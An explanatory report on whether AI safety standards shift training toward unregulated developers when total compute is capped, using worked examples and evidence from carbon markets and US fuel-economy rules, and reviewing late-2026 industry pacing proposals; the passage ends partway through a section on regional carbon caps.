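# Whether AI safety standards shift training to unregulated compute when total compute is capped

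## What are compute caps and AI safety standards, and does any cap bind today?

A compute cap limits how much computation AI developers may do. An AI safety standard is a requirement on how a developer trains, tests, secures or releases a model. AI companies and policy researchers have proposed both. Under a cap, a standard that makes one developer train less may leave more computation for a developer the standard does not cover. Economists call this kind of offset the waterbed effect, because pressing down on one side of a waterbed makes the other side rise.

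Suppose a country caps its developers at 100,000 AI chips in total, and two companies use 50,000 each. A new safety standard covers Company A but not Company B, perhaps because B trains many small models and the standard applies to large ones. A must now test each model for two months before training the next, so it needs only 40,000 chips. B already wanted more chips and takes the other 10,000. The country still uses 100,000 chips, but the number outside the standard has risen from 50,000 to 60,000. Whether the country is safer depends on how dangerous B's extra training is compared with the training A gave up, and on how much safer the standard makes A's remaining work.

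### Compute and why regulators count it

Training a model means running data through it and adjusting its parameters, the stored numbers that determine its output. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define training compute as the total number of operations this takes. It is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP measures the total number of operations, not the number per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion such operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10,000 of these chips about a year, even running nonstop at that rate.

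Compute appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate how much a training run will use before it starts, when there is no model yet to test. The company that owns the data centre can confirm the figure without learning the developer's secrets. Compute also roughly tracks capability. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors shrink in a regular way as its training compute grows, a pattern described by scaling laws. A developer who avoids a compute rule by training with less compute will, other things equal, end up with a weaker model, so the rule still largely achieves its aim.

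But algorithms improve, so a fixed number of FLOP yields more capability over time. For this reason, Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds to serve as a first filter that picks out models for closer examination, and generally not to determine which precautions a developer must take. A staff member of METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, goes further in a personal comment reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, arguing that efficiency gains account for so much of the recent acceleration that compute alone is a poor measure to use for slowing it.

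People also disagree about which compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first run on a very large body of data, because the fine-tuning that follows usually took about 1% as much compute. That was a fair position in 2024, but it looks weaker now. thezvi reads OpenAI's own figures as showing that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from work after pre-training, which a cap on pre-training would not have counted. A recital in the European Union's AI Act counts fine-tuning and synthetic data generation as well as pre-training.

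Chips do other work besides training. Inference means running a finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question. Capability research covers everything that makes models more able. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) include four things in it: training, experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, and any inference inside the company that serves these ends. In their example company, capability research takes 64% of all compute and serving customers takes 19%. They admit that they cannot draw a sharp line between capability research and inference for customers. Some of what a model produces for customers may later be used to train its successor.

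### Four limits, and which of them can act as a waterbed

People use "compute cap" loosely for at least four different limits.

| Limit | What it fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate cap | The total compute that a group of developers, a country or the world may use in a period | All developers in a country may together use 10²⁷ FLOP a year |
| Per-run ceiling | The compute of any single training run, with no limit on the number of runs | No run may exceed 10²⁶ FLOP |
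| Share cap | The fraction of a company's compute that may go to one use | At most 15% may go to capability research |
| Limit on chip supply | The number of chips that a group of users can obtain | A government licenses only so many chips for export to a country |

An aggregate cap can produce a waterbed effect if it binds, meaning that developers would use more compute without it. If the country in the opening example had allowed 150,000 chips while A and B wanted only 100,000 between them, B would already have had all the chips it wanted to buy. A's 10,000 would have gone unused, and the standard would have cut total compute by that full amount.

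A per-run ceiling cannot by itself shift training to unregulated compute. If no run may exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, developer B may train a model of that size whether or not developer A does, so A's restraint doesn't let B train anything more. The weakness of a per-run ceiling is that a developer can carry out as many runs just below it as money and chips allow.

Share caps are harder to classify. If A and B have 50,000 chips each and a cap of 15%, each may use 7,500 for capability research. A standard that slows A's research does not raise B's limit, but A can shift its own 7,500 chips from a model the standard covers to one it does not, which is a small waterbed effect inside a single company. A can also rent 10,000 chips to B, which raises B's limit to 9,000 and lowers A's to 6,000. The total is still 15,000, so a share cap on every company, combined with a fixed stock of chips, amounts to an aggregate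 cap on capability research, with allowances that move with the chips. If B is exempt from the share cap, it can use all 10,000 rented chips for capability research.

A share cap can also be set through minimums for every other use of compute. *How to pace the US frontier*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in August 2026, suggests reserving at least 70% of compute for serving outside customers and at least 25% for safety research with published results, which leaves at most 5% for capability research. It says the compute freed by such rules should earn revenue or go to safety research. This recommendation concerns compute that stays inside the company.

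While chips are scarce, a limit on their supply works like an aggregate cap, except that it applies to every use of a chip, not just training. If A gives up chips, some or all of them may therefore go to inference instead of uncovered training.

### What a safety standard requires

A compute cap limits the total amount of compute used for training, whereas a safety standard lets developers train as much as they like if they meet its conditions. For example, under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against intruders. The 10²⁵ threshold only triggers these duties, and a company may exceed it any number of times. Other standards would be based on results. AI Futures Project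 suggests that outside assessors estimate how much existential risk each company creates and that the government keep it below a maximum, such as 1% a month.

Standards can still raise or lower the amount of compute a developer uses. A required delay, or a ban on training until security improves, frees chips. Testing and monitoring use chips, and safer training methods use more of them when they are less efficient. AI Futures Project, for example, imagines companies agreeing to use safer algorithms that need ten times the compute. Under a binding aggregate cap, such a standard could draw compute away from uncovered developers, because covered developers would bid for more. The waterbed worry therefore applies to standards that lower covered developers' demand for compute, and whether a standard does so has to be checked case by case.

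In November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lowered its demand for compute by holding itself to a stricter standard of its own, although no cap was involved. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), it postponed pre-training its next flagship model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to strengthen the model's safeguards. Smaller research projects continued in the meantime, and the company expects them to make up some of the lost time, though far from all of it.

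### The position in December 2026

No law in force anywhere appears to cap aggregate training compute. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) covers many AI bills in Congress, on chip exports, incident reports, disclosure and audits, but none of them limits total training compute. The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set national quotas for chips, but the government withdrew it before companies had to comply. Treaties that would restrict training worldwide exist only as proposals. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that "pacing", the current word for deliberately slowing AI development, has no agreed operational meaning.

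In November 2026 the companies themselves made a series of proposals. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at OpenAI, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. It is *e* raised to the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that none of them will cross until people can monitor and understand AI behaviour well enough. He named neither a first limit nor a starting date (The Straits Times, *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*).

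Pachocki's proposal limits capability, however much compute a developer uses to reach it. It sets no shared total, so a developer that stops short of the limit does not let its rivals go further. But capability is hard to measure. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. As an invented example, suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 700. The one that splits it into 1,000 tokens averages 0.70 per token, and the one that splits it into 1,250 averages 0.56. According to the summary in Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki concedes that comparing companies is hard and that perplexity does not capture the large gains from letting a model reason step by step before it answers.

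In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement of AI capabilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he listed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. He rejects a halt to development as infeasible and undesirable.

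Only the last two principles, as UA.News reports them, would limit development. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait some 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful new model to improve later ones, with narrow exceptions for safety work. For pacing, Amodei considers two designs. The law could limit the compute that companies devote to raising capabilities, or it could forbid them to train or deploy models above a certain capability without matching safeguards. He prefers the second and would leave the thresholds to a government agency. The first is the only design in these proposals that limits compute, and it would apply to capability research but not to inference.

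Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who head OpenAI, answered within hours. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people". The limits would loosen as safety techniques improve, and developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) adds that OpenAI regards perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as the most promising basis for the thresholds. These too are limits on capability, and the statement does not specify what a government would do about a company that ignored them.

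OpenAI's reason for wanting common rules is close to the waterbed worry. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes OpenAI as saying that shared standards would keep more cautious developers from ending up at a disadvantage. OpenAI says it faced such a disadvantage itself when it paused training of its most capable models in September. Even without a cap on compute, a less careful rival can gain customers and market position from a more cautious developer. Under a cap, the rival can also gain chips.

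A chip shortage can open that route even without a law. Chip factories take years to build, so higher prices do little to increase the number of advanced chips that reach the market in a given year. If every chip is in use and more buyers are waiting, 10,000 chips given up by one developer go to the next buyer, just as they would under an aggregate cap. This lasts only until high prices have paid for enough new factories for supply to meet demand. After that, one developer declining chips no longer affects how many another can get. Testing whether the shortage binds worldwide today would require measuring how soon another user takes the chips a developer gives up, and whether that user trains with them. Published measurements of this are hard to find.

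There is at least indirect evidence that chip supply limits Chinese developers. US export controls restrict their access to advanced chips, and Lau and colleagues report that in November the Commerce Department acted against a loophole that had let Chinese companies rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. A company that rents compute abroad probably wants more than it can get at home. However, the controls do not cap the world's total compute, because the manufacturer can sell buyers in other countries the chips it withholds from China.

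## Why does a saving under a binding cap reappear elsewhere?

When one group of users saves some of a capped resource, the price falls and other users buy more. If the cap is fixed and binding, they keep buying until total use returns to its previous level. This happens even if nobody intends it or knows why the price fell.

Economists worked this out for the European Union's emissions trading system, which limits the total carbon dioxide from power stations, factories and flights within Europe. A company needs one permit for each tonne it emits, and companies can sell permits to one another. *The Economics of Coal Phaseouts* (2024) explains that when Germany closes coal plants, the plants stop needing permits but the supply of permits stays the same, so the price falls and emissions elsewhere rise for a time. Grischa Perino, an environmental economist at the University of Hamburg, told CLICCS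 (2026), the university's climate research cluster, that "the whole thing is a zero-sum game" unless someone reduces the number of permits.

A cap on compute with tradable permits would work the same way. A safety standard makes covered training more expensive, because developers must wait, hire staff or pay for audits. Some runs are no longer worth the cost, so covered developers want fewer permits and the price of a permit falls. Uncovered developers who had shelved a run as too expensive can now afford it. The price stops falling once every permit has a user again. If a chip shortage sets the limit instead of permits, the rental price of chips falls in the same way and uncovered developers rent the freed chips.

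### An example with 100 units of compute

In this example with invented numbers, a government issues permits for 100 units of compute. A permit costs *p* per unit, and complying with the safety standard costs *t* per unit of covered training. Covered developers pay both and buy 90 − (*p* + *t*) units. Uncovered developers pay only for the permit and buy 30 − *p* units.

| Compliance cost *t* | Permit price *p* | Covered training | Uncovered training | Total |
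|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 10 | 5 | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| 20 | 0 | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| 30 | 0 | 60 | 30 | 90 |

If *t* rose from 0 to 10 and the permit price stayed at 10, covered developers would cut their use from 80 units to 70, and ten permits would have no buyer. The price therefore falls to 5, at which point covered developers have bought back five of the ten permits and uncovered developers have bought the other five.

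The fall in price also changes who pays for the standard. The cost of covered training rises from 10 to 15 per unit, rather than to 20, because cheaper permits offset half the compliance cost. Uncovered developers pay 5 instead of 10, so the standard works like a subsidy for them. Whoever sells the permits loses money. If that is the government, its revenue drops from 1,000 to 500.

At *t* = 20, permits are free and uncovered developers have all the compute they want. Any further cut by covered developers lowers total use, because nobody else wants the compute they give up. At *t* = 30, total use falls to 90 and the cap no longer binds.

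### What share of the saving moves

When covered training uses less compute, the displaced share is the fraction of the freed compute that goes to uncovered training. In the example, it is 100% until permits become free. To find it more generally, suppose that each time the price falls by 1, uncovered developers buy *u* more units and suppliers offer *s* fewer. Under a fixed cap, *s* is zero. It is above zero if the government withdraws permits as they get cheaper or, without a cap, if chipmakers build less when prices are low.

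Now let the price fall by some amount *x*. Uncovered use rises by *ux* and supply shrinks by *sx*. Every unit supplied still has a user, so covered use must have fallen by the sum of the two, *ux* + *sx*. Uncovered training has taken over *ux* of that, which gives

displaced share = *ux* / (*ux* + *sx*) = *u* / (*u* + *s*).

With a hard cap, *s* = 0 and the share is 100%, whatever the size of *u*. If *u* and *s* are both 2, the share is 50%. In that case, a price fall of 3 would mean that covered developers gave up 12 units, of which uncovered developers took 6 and the other 6 left the market.

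This formula does not depend on how sensitive covered developers are to price, although that sensitivity affects how much compute moves. If they buy *c* fewer units for each increase of 1 in their cost, the permit price falls by *ct* / (*c* + *u* + *s*). In the example that is 10 / 2, or 5. Covered developers who hardly react to cost give up little compute, but under a hard cap uncovered developers take all the compute they give up.

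If *u* and *s* are both zero, the formula is undefined. In that case, uncovered developers don't want more compute at any price, so permits get cheaper until covered developers have bought back everything they gave up. If demand or supply is curved, *u* and *s* are the slopes at the current price, so the formula holds only for small changes.

Applying the formula to AI training would require estimates of *u* and *s*, which nobody appears to have made. In a chip shortage, *s* starts close to zero and grows as new factories open, which reduces the displaced share.

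Some displacement can happen even where no law fixes the total. *Climate Policy and The Energy Transition* (2026) models a climate policy that covers firms but not households. The policy changes fossil energy prices, and some emissions move from firms to households within the same country.

### The formula from climate economics

Perino, Ritz and van Benthem (2019), in *Overlapping Climate Policies*, ask how much a national measure, such as a coal phase-out or a flight tax, reduces emissions when the country also belongs to a wider carbon market. Perino and colleagues published the final version in *The Economic Journal* in 2025. Their answer is

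change in total emissions = (1 − *L*) × (1 − *W*) × change in the country's own demand for emissions.

The two terms represent two ways a saving can disappear. *L* covers what happens in the product market while the permit price stays the same. If Germany generates less electricity from coal, for example, it may import more from Polish coal plants, which then need more permits. *W*, the waterbed effect, is the share of the remaining fall in permit demand that comes back once permits get cheaper. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Has Europe’s Emissions Trading Scheme Taken Away a Country’s Ability to Reduce Emissions?*, a plain-language version by the same three economists, gives an example in which a country cuts its power-sector emissions by 100 tonnes. Emissions from imports offset a third of that cut, and the waterbed effect is 50%, so total emissions fall by about 33 tonnes.

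For compute, the terms translate like this.

| Term | In a carbon market | Under a compute cap |
|---|---|---|
| Change in own demand | Fewer permits wanted by the country that acts | Less compute wanted by covered developers, at the old price |
| *L* | Other countries produce what the first one stops producing | Customers switch to uncovered developers, who then need more compute |
| *W* | Cheaper permits raise emissions throughout the system | Cheaper permits or chips raise compute use by all developers |
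| Change in total | Emissions in the whole system | Compute used under the cap |

Perino and colleagues call *L* "internal carbon leakage". "Customer switching" is a better name here, because leakage usually means that an activity moves outside the cap, while *L* measures only movement inside it.

*W* also differs from the displaced share because it counts every freed unit that is used again, including those that covered developers buy back. Suppose *c*, *u* and *s* all equal 2, and a standard lowers covered demand by 12 units at the old price. The price then falls by 2. Covered developers buy back 4 units, uncovered developers buy 4 more, and supply shrinks by 4. Eight of the 12 units are used again, so *W* is 67%. Covered developers end up using 8 fewer units than before, and uncovered developers take 4 of those, so the displaced share is 50%. Under a hard cap, both figures are 100%.

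Under a hard cap *W* = 1, so the formula gives zero whatever *L* is. For carbon dioxide, only the total matters, because a tonne does the same damage wherever it comes from. But a unit of compute may be more dangerous in one developer's hands than in another's, so the split between covered and uncovered training matters even when the total is fixed. Customer switching makes the split worse by shifting compute to uncovered developers. In the 100-unit example with *t* = 10, covered and uncovered developers split the compute 75 to 25 without switching. If customers tired of waiting for covered models move to uncovered developers, who then want 6 more units at any given price, the permit price settles at 8 and the split becomes 72 to 28.

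In the model of Perino and colleagues, more production moves to rivals, and *L* is larger, when the rivals already have a large share of the market, when they can expand easily, and when customers are unwilling to go without the product. Their illustration has rivals with 20% of the market and fairly insensitive customers. The rivals replace 67% of the lost output if they can expand very easily, and less than 30% if expanding is harder. If rivals that can expand very easily also emit twice as much per unit of output, their added emissions equal 133% of the emissions saved, so the measure raises total demand for permits. The same would happen in AI if an uncovered developer had inefficient software that needed twice the compute to serve the same customer. Permits would then become more expensive, and covered training would shrink further.

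*L* can also be negative. Subsidies for wind power lower the price of electricity, so coal plants in neighbouring countries cut back too. In the interview with CLICCS, Perino therefore advises governments to reduce demand for polluting products instead of closing individual plants. Most AI safety standards resemble plant closures, since they restrict some producers without reducing customers' demand.

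### What full displacement requires

Uncovered training uses all the compute that covered training gives up only if four conditions hold. The right-hand column of the table shows what happens in the 100-unit example when each one fails.

| Condition | What breaks it | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The cap still binds under the standard | Covered demand falls so far that permits are left over | At *t* = 30, covered use falls by 20, uncovered use rises by 10, and 10 units go unused |
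| The cap stays fixed | The government withdraws permits when they become cheap | With a minimum price of 8 and *t* = 10, the split is 72 to 22, and 6 permits go unsold |
| Permits can pass from covered to uncovered developers | Each group has its own quota and may not sell it | With quotas of 80 and 20 and *t* = 20, covered use falls to 70, uncovered use stays at 20, and 10 units go unused |
| Some uncovered developer wants more compute | The standard applies to everyone at the same cost | At *t* = 10 the permit price falls to zero and the split stays at 80 to 20 |

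A minimum price stops displacement only once the market price has fallen to it. In the example, the price first falls from 10 to 8, which lets uncovered developers take two more units. After that, each further unit that covered developers give up is a true saving. They give up eight units in total and uncovered developers take two, so 25% of the reduction is displaced. Several North American carbon markets have minimum prices. A government that plans a measure years ahead can't know whether the price will be at the minimum by then, so Perino and colleagues use probabilities. If there is a 30% chance that the price will be at the minimum, where the waterbed effect is zero, the expected waterbed effect of a small measure is 70%.

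A ban on trade keeps uncovered developers from growing, but it also gives covered developers less reason to cut back. If they can't sell any of their quota of 80, they still use all 80 units at *t* = 10, because an unused permit is worth nothing to them. They start to cut back only when the compliance cost rises above 10. The ban also doesn't stop a company that trains both kinds of model from moving compute between projects, since this involves no sale. Pollution rules can have a similar effect. According to *Competing firms, competing regulators* (2026), Goulder and colleagues found in 2012 that strict regional limits within a uniform federal standard give firms more room under the federal standard, which they use in regions without strict limits.

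The fourth condition fails in the example because the standard costs everyone the same per unit. If compliance cost small developers far more per unit than large ones, compute would move from small developers to large ones, though the standard would still cover all of it. If the cap applies to every use of a chip, companies that want compute for inference could outbid both groups.

### A cap that adjusts: the EU's reserve

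The EU's experience shows how hard it is to design a cap that shrinks when demand falls. Until 2018 the cap in its emissions trading system was fixed, and the waterbed effect was 100%. A reform that year made the supply of permits depend on how many went unused.

Companies may save permits for later years, and the stock of saved permits is called the bank. Perino and colleagues describe the rules as they stood in 2022. If the bank exceeded 833 million permits at the end of a year, the EU withheld some permits from auction over a later 12-month period and put them into a Market Stability Reserve. It withheld a number equal to 24% of the bank at first, and 12% from 2023. The EU permanently cancelled any permits in the reserve above a certain limit.

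Suppose a coal plant closes and 100 permits it would have used go into the bank. At a rate of 12%, the EU holds back 12 extra permits in the first year, which leaves the bank 88 larger than it would have been. The next year it holds back 12% of those 88, and so on. After five years, 47 of the 100 have gone into the reserve, where the EU eventually cancels them, and companies can still use the other 53. The waterbed effect is therefore 53%, assuming the bank stays above the threshold and ignoring changes in the permit price. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy digest gives the same figure for 2025. The figure for 2020 is 21%, because a permit saved then would spend more years in a large bank. The digest assumes that the cap is fixed again after 2030, so the effect returns to 100%. The EU has since changed some of the rules, so these numbers illustrate how the reserve works but may not match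 its present effect.

In the title of a 2018 article, Perino described the reform as a temporary puncture in the waterbed. In slides for a talk in Helsinki, Perino (2019) was less positive, writing that the system had been "clear but often unintuitive" and that national governments now had to deal with a "highly complex" one.

Gerlagh, Heijmans and Rosendahl (2021) show in *An endogenous emissions cap produces a green paradox* that the reserve can make a measure increase total emissions if a government announces it long before carrying it out. Suppose Germany announces today that it will close coal plants in ten years. Companies expect permits to be cheap by then, so they sell or use them now instead of saving them. The price drops at once and emissions rise. With fewer permits saved, the EU withholds and cancels fewer permits, so the cap ends up higher than it would have been without the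 announcement.

A two-period version of this with invented numbers shows how much depends on timing. Suppose that for every 10 permits companies save in the first period, the government issues 5 fewer in the second, and that demand reacts equally to price in both periods. Suppose also that a measure reduces demand for permits by 30.

- If the whole reduction comes in the first period, permits get cheaper and other users take up part of it. First-period emissions still fall by 20, the bank grows by 20, and the government withdraws 10 permits. Total emissions fall by 10.
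- If the whole reduction comes in the second period, the price falls in the first period too. First-period emissions rise by 20, the bank shrinks by 20, and the government withdraws 10 fewer permits. Total emissions rise by 10.

Perino and colleagues give the general formula for two periods:

*W* = (1 − *rb*) / (1 − *rk*).

Here *r* is the number of permits the government withdraws for each one saved, *b* is the share of the reduction that comes in the first period, and *k* is the share of the market's response to price in that period. In the example *r* and *k* are both one half, so the waterbed effect is 67% for an early reduction (*b* = 1) and 133% for a late one (*b* = 0). The measure backfires whenever *b* is smaller than *k*.

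Adjusting the numbers in the rules would not remove the problem. *Endogenous Emission Caps Always Induce a Green Paradox* (Gerlagh, Heijmans and Rosendahl, 2019) proves that whenever the supply of permits depends on quantities, as it does in the EU, some reduction in demand will raise total emissions. Perino told CLICCS that the remedy is to make supply depend on price, with fewer permits issued when the price falls and more when it rises. News of a future coal closure lowers the price immediately, so the government would immediately issue fewer permits. In the two-period model of Perino and colleagues, the timing of an announced measure makes no difference under a price-based rule, and the waterbed effect stays between zero and 100%.

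The EU has kept its quantity rule but weakened it. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* reports that the EU has cancelled more than 3 billion permits since 2023. In October 2026 negotiators agreed to raise the threshold above which the EU cancels permits in the reserve from 400 million to 700 million. Adnkronos' *Ets, l'Europarlamento cambia le regole del mercato della CO₂* reports that the European Parliament approved the change on 24 November, but national governments still had to adopt it formally. If the reserve holds 600 million permits, the EU will no longer cancel the 200 million above the old threshold. Those permits can return to the market later, so a saving that put them in the reserve may only postpone emissions.

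A compute cap would run into the timing problem only if developers could save permits. Under a plain shortage of chips they have nothing to save, because a chip-hour that nobody uses today is gone. But if a government let developers carry permits over from year to year and cancelled some of the unused ones, announcing a standard early could backfire, just as it can with a coal phase-out. Developers who learned in 2027 that a costly safety standard would begin in 2030 would expect permits to be cheap in 2030, so they would have less reason to save them and would train more in the meantime. Governments usually leave this kind of gap between announcing a standard and enforcing it, so that companies can prepare.

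### Standards that use compute

The analysis so far assumes that compliance requires money or time from developers. If it requires compute, training can shift towards covered developers instead.

If a standard in the 100-unit example requires one unit of testing for every unit of covered training and adds no other cost, each unit of covered training takes two permits. At a permit price of *p*, covered developers then train 90 − 2*p* units and use twice that much compute. The permit price rises from 10 to 22. Covered developers use 92 units of compute, 46 for training and 46 for testing, and uncovered training falls from 20 units to 8. Total compute use is still 100 units, but total training falls from 100 units to 54.

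This happens because covered developers in the example are not very sensitive to price. At the old permit price of 10, the standard would raise the cost of a unit of training from 10 to 20, and developers would cut training from 80 units to 70. But those 70 units would need 140 permits, up from 80, so the permit price has to rise. In general, if a standard doubles the compute needed per unit of training, covered demand for compute rises as long as developers would keep more than half of their training at the old permit price. If the standard triples the compute needed, they must keep more than a third.

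A heavy enough requirement would reverse the shift. If covered training took eight times the compute, covered developers would carry out only 10 units of training, and compute would again be split 80 to 20 between covered and uncovered developers. At ten times, the figure that AI Futures Project imagines for safer algorithms, covered developers would use about 78 units of compute and uncovered developers about 22. Delays also counteract the shift. If the standard that doubles compute also delayed training, at a cost of 30 per unit, the two effects would cancel exactly, and a longer delay would send compute to uncovered developers.

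The outcome also depends on what the cap counts. If it applied only to capability research, safety testing would need no permits, so requiring tests would not raise permit prices. Testing would still take chips from uncovered developers if chips were scarce. If chips were plentiful, the standard would affect the permit market only through its other effects, such as delays, which would again leave more permits for uncovered training.

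## How large has displacement been under emissions and fuel-economy rules?

Published estimates of displacement range from about 13% to 86% of the saving. Most of the high estimates come from simulations, including several of rules that never took effect. Researchers have observed displacement directly in fewer cases, and it was smaller in those cases.

### A strict state rule inside a national average

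The closest parallel to a safety standard under a compute cap is a plan by 14 US states to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. These "Pavley limits" would have required carmakers to start cutting emissions per mile in 2009 and reach a cut of about 30% by 2016. A weaker federal fuel-economy standard, CAFE, already applied in every state. Goulder, Jacobsen and van Benthem (2012), in *Unintended consequences from nested state and federal regulations*, asked how much of the states' emissions savings carmakers would undo by selling less fuel-efficient cars elsewhere.

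They could do so because CAFE applies to the average of all the cars a manufacturer sells in the country. In 2009 the average had to reach 27.5 miles per gallon for passenger cars and 23.1 for light trucks, a class that includes SUVs. Selling very efficient cars in California raises a company's national average, which leaves it room to sell less efficient ones in Texas.

Suppose a carmaker sells 100 cars, 40 of them in Pavley states, and each gets 25 miles per gallon, just meeting the national standard. If every car drives 100 miles, each uses 4 gallons and the fleet uses 400. The Pavley states then require 33.3 miles per gallon, which cuts their 40 cars' fuel use from 160 gallons to 120. The national standard still allows the fleet 400 gallons, so the other 60 cars can use 280 instead of 240. Their fuel economy can fall to 21.4 miles per gallon, in which case the country saves no fuel.

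A share cap on compute would allow the same shift. Suppose a company has 50,000 chips and may use 15% of them, or 7,500, for capability research. It has 20,000 of its chips in California, which then passes a law allowing only 10%. The company cuts capability research there from 3,000 chips to 2,000 and raises it in other states from 4,500 to 5,500.

*Unintended Consequences from Nested State & Federal Regulations* (Goulder, Jacobsen and van Benthem, 2009), the working paper behind the 2012 article, describes the simulation in detail. Seven groups of carmakers choose prices and fuel economy to maximise profit under both state and federal rules. Households choose among new cars, used cars up to 18 years old, and other goods. The model takes the make-up of the fleet from 2006 sales, buyers' responses to price from an internal General Motors model, and the cost of better fuel economy from engineering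 studies. In the main scenario, the adopting states include Illinois and Delaware and account for 41.5% of the car market.

In the first year, with a state standard of 24.4 miles per gallon, new cars in the adopting states use about 9% less gasoline. New cars in other states offset about 71% of that saving and used cars offset another 9%, so displacement is about 80%. In 2020 it is still above 70%.

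Displacement stays below 100% partly because some carmakers already beat CAFE, so the state rule gives them no new room to sell large cars in other states. The others have to lower their prices to sell more large cars there, which makes the shift less profitable. A strict enough state rule can also raise a carmaker's average so far that CAFE no longer restricts it. With a state standard of 30 miles per gallon, this happens to some manufacturers, and first-year displacement drops to about 55%. The same thing happened in the 100-unit compute example once permits were free.

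In the simulation, new technology barely reduces displacement, even though a more efficient engine developed for California also works in Texas. Better engines raise the national average too, which loosens CAFE further, and carmakers respond by selling more large cars. Displacement into other states' new cars nearly disappears only when inventions that carmakers can use everywhere account for more than 95% of fuel-economy improvements. Goulder and colleagues consider a share of about 40% realistic.

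The number of states that take part matters more. If California acted alone, each gallon saved would cost $9.67, because carmakers could easily sell their less efficient cars in the rest of the country. The cost would fall to $7.77 if all the states that planned to join did so, and to $2.99 if every state adopted the rule. As more states join, carmakers have fewer buyers outside the group for their large cars.

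#### How far to trust the figure

The estimate changed between versions of the paper. A May 2009 draft of *Impacts of State-Level Limits on Greenhouse Gases per Mile* (Goulder, Jacobsen and van Benthem, 2009) put displacement at around 80% and attributed a third of it to used cars. By August the central estimate was about 70%, of which used cars contributed only about 5 percentage points. When Goulder and colleagues varied assumptions in that version, such as the strictness of the state rule and how readily owners scrap old cars, most results fell between 53% and 75%. The abstract of the published version, *Unintended Consequences From Nested State and Federal Regulations*, gives 74% for the first phase of the state limits and 65% for the second.

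A more serious doubt is whether CAFE was binding at all. In the model, each extra mile per gallon costs carmakers between $50 and $600 per vehicle. Anderson and Sallee had inferred a cost of only $8 to $18 from carmakers' use of a loophole in the rules. If they were right, CAFE hardly restricted carmakers in 2009, and loosening it would have changed little. Goulder and colleagues therefore ran a version in which CAFE costs carmakers nothing in the first year. Displacement over the whole period was still 69%, because the federal standard was due to rise steeply and would have become binding by the second year. The result depends heavily on how strict the federal standard was going to become.

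Nobody could check the forecast against car sales, because in May 2009 the Obama administration agreed to tighten the federal standard to match the states' goals, and the states gave up their separate effort. The 74% is a forecast of what would have happened without that agreement.

### State action under a federal limit

In *Challenges from State-Federal Interactions in U.S. Climate Change Policy*, Goulder and Stavins (2011) examined the second phase of the Pavley limits and extended the argument beyond cars to state rules for renewable or clean electricity inside a similar federal rule. In both cases, a state's extra effort may not reduce national emissions, and it can make the national reduction more expensive by concentrating it in one place.

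The problem comes from fixing a quantity, as a federal cap does. If the federal government instead charges $20 for every tonne emitted, a cut in California does not change the charge, so companies elsewhere have no reason to emit more. In the displacement formula, the charge makes *s* infinitely large, so the displaced share is zero. Goulder and Stavins note in a related paper that a federal standard usually avoids the problem too if manufacturers cannot average their performance across states. A carmaker would then have to meet the federal standard in Texas as well as in California.

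State and federal rules may also cover different things. For example, a compute cap might apply to all capability research, and a safety standard only to large models. Goulder and Stavins say that when rules partly overlap, the outcome depends on which rule covers more and which is stricter for the sources that both cover.

Supporters of state action reply that states try out policies and bring federal legislation closer. The Pavley limits give this some support, since a stricter national standard followed them. In a simulation by Goulder and colleagues, the state limits save 4.0 billion gallons of gasoline by 2020, while an equal increase in the federal standard saves 9.8 billion. If pressure from the states produced the federal agreement, it saved more gasoline than their own limits would have. Displacement estimates leave out this political effect. A state AI standard could also prompt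 federal action, although it might instead satisfy the public and take pressure off Congress.

### Power plants outside a regional carbon cap

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) caps carbon dioxide from power plants in a group of northeastern US states. Plants in neighbouring states outside the cap need no permits. If permits make coal power in New York more expensive, a utility there can buy electricity from those plants over shared power lines. This is leakage rather than a waterbed effect, because no cap limits the neighbouring states' total emissions.

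Fell and Maniloff (2018), in *Leakage in regional environmental policy*, used detailed records of electricity generation and transmission to test whether the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) shifted generation outside the region it covered. Although permits were cheap, RGGI reduced coal-fired generation inside the region, and generation from efficient gas plants rose in the surrounding areas.

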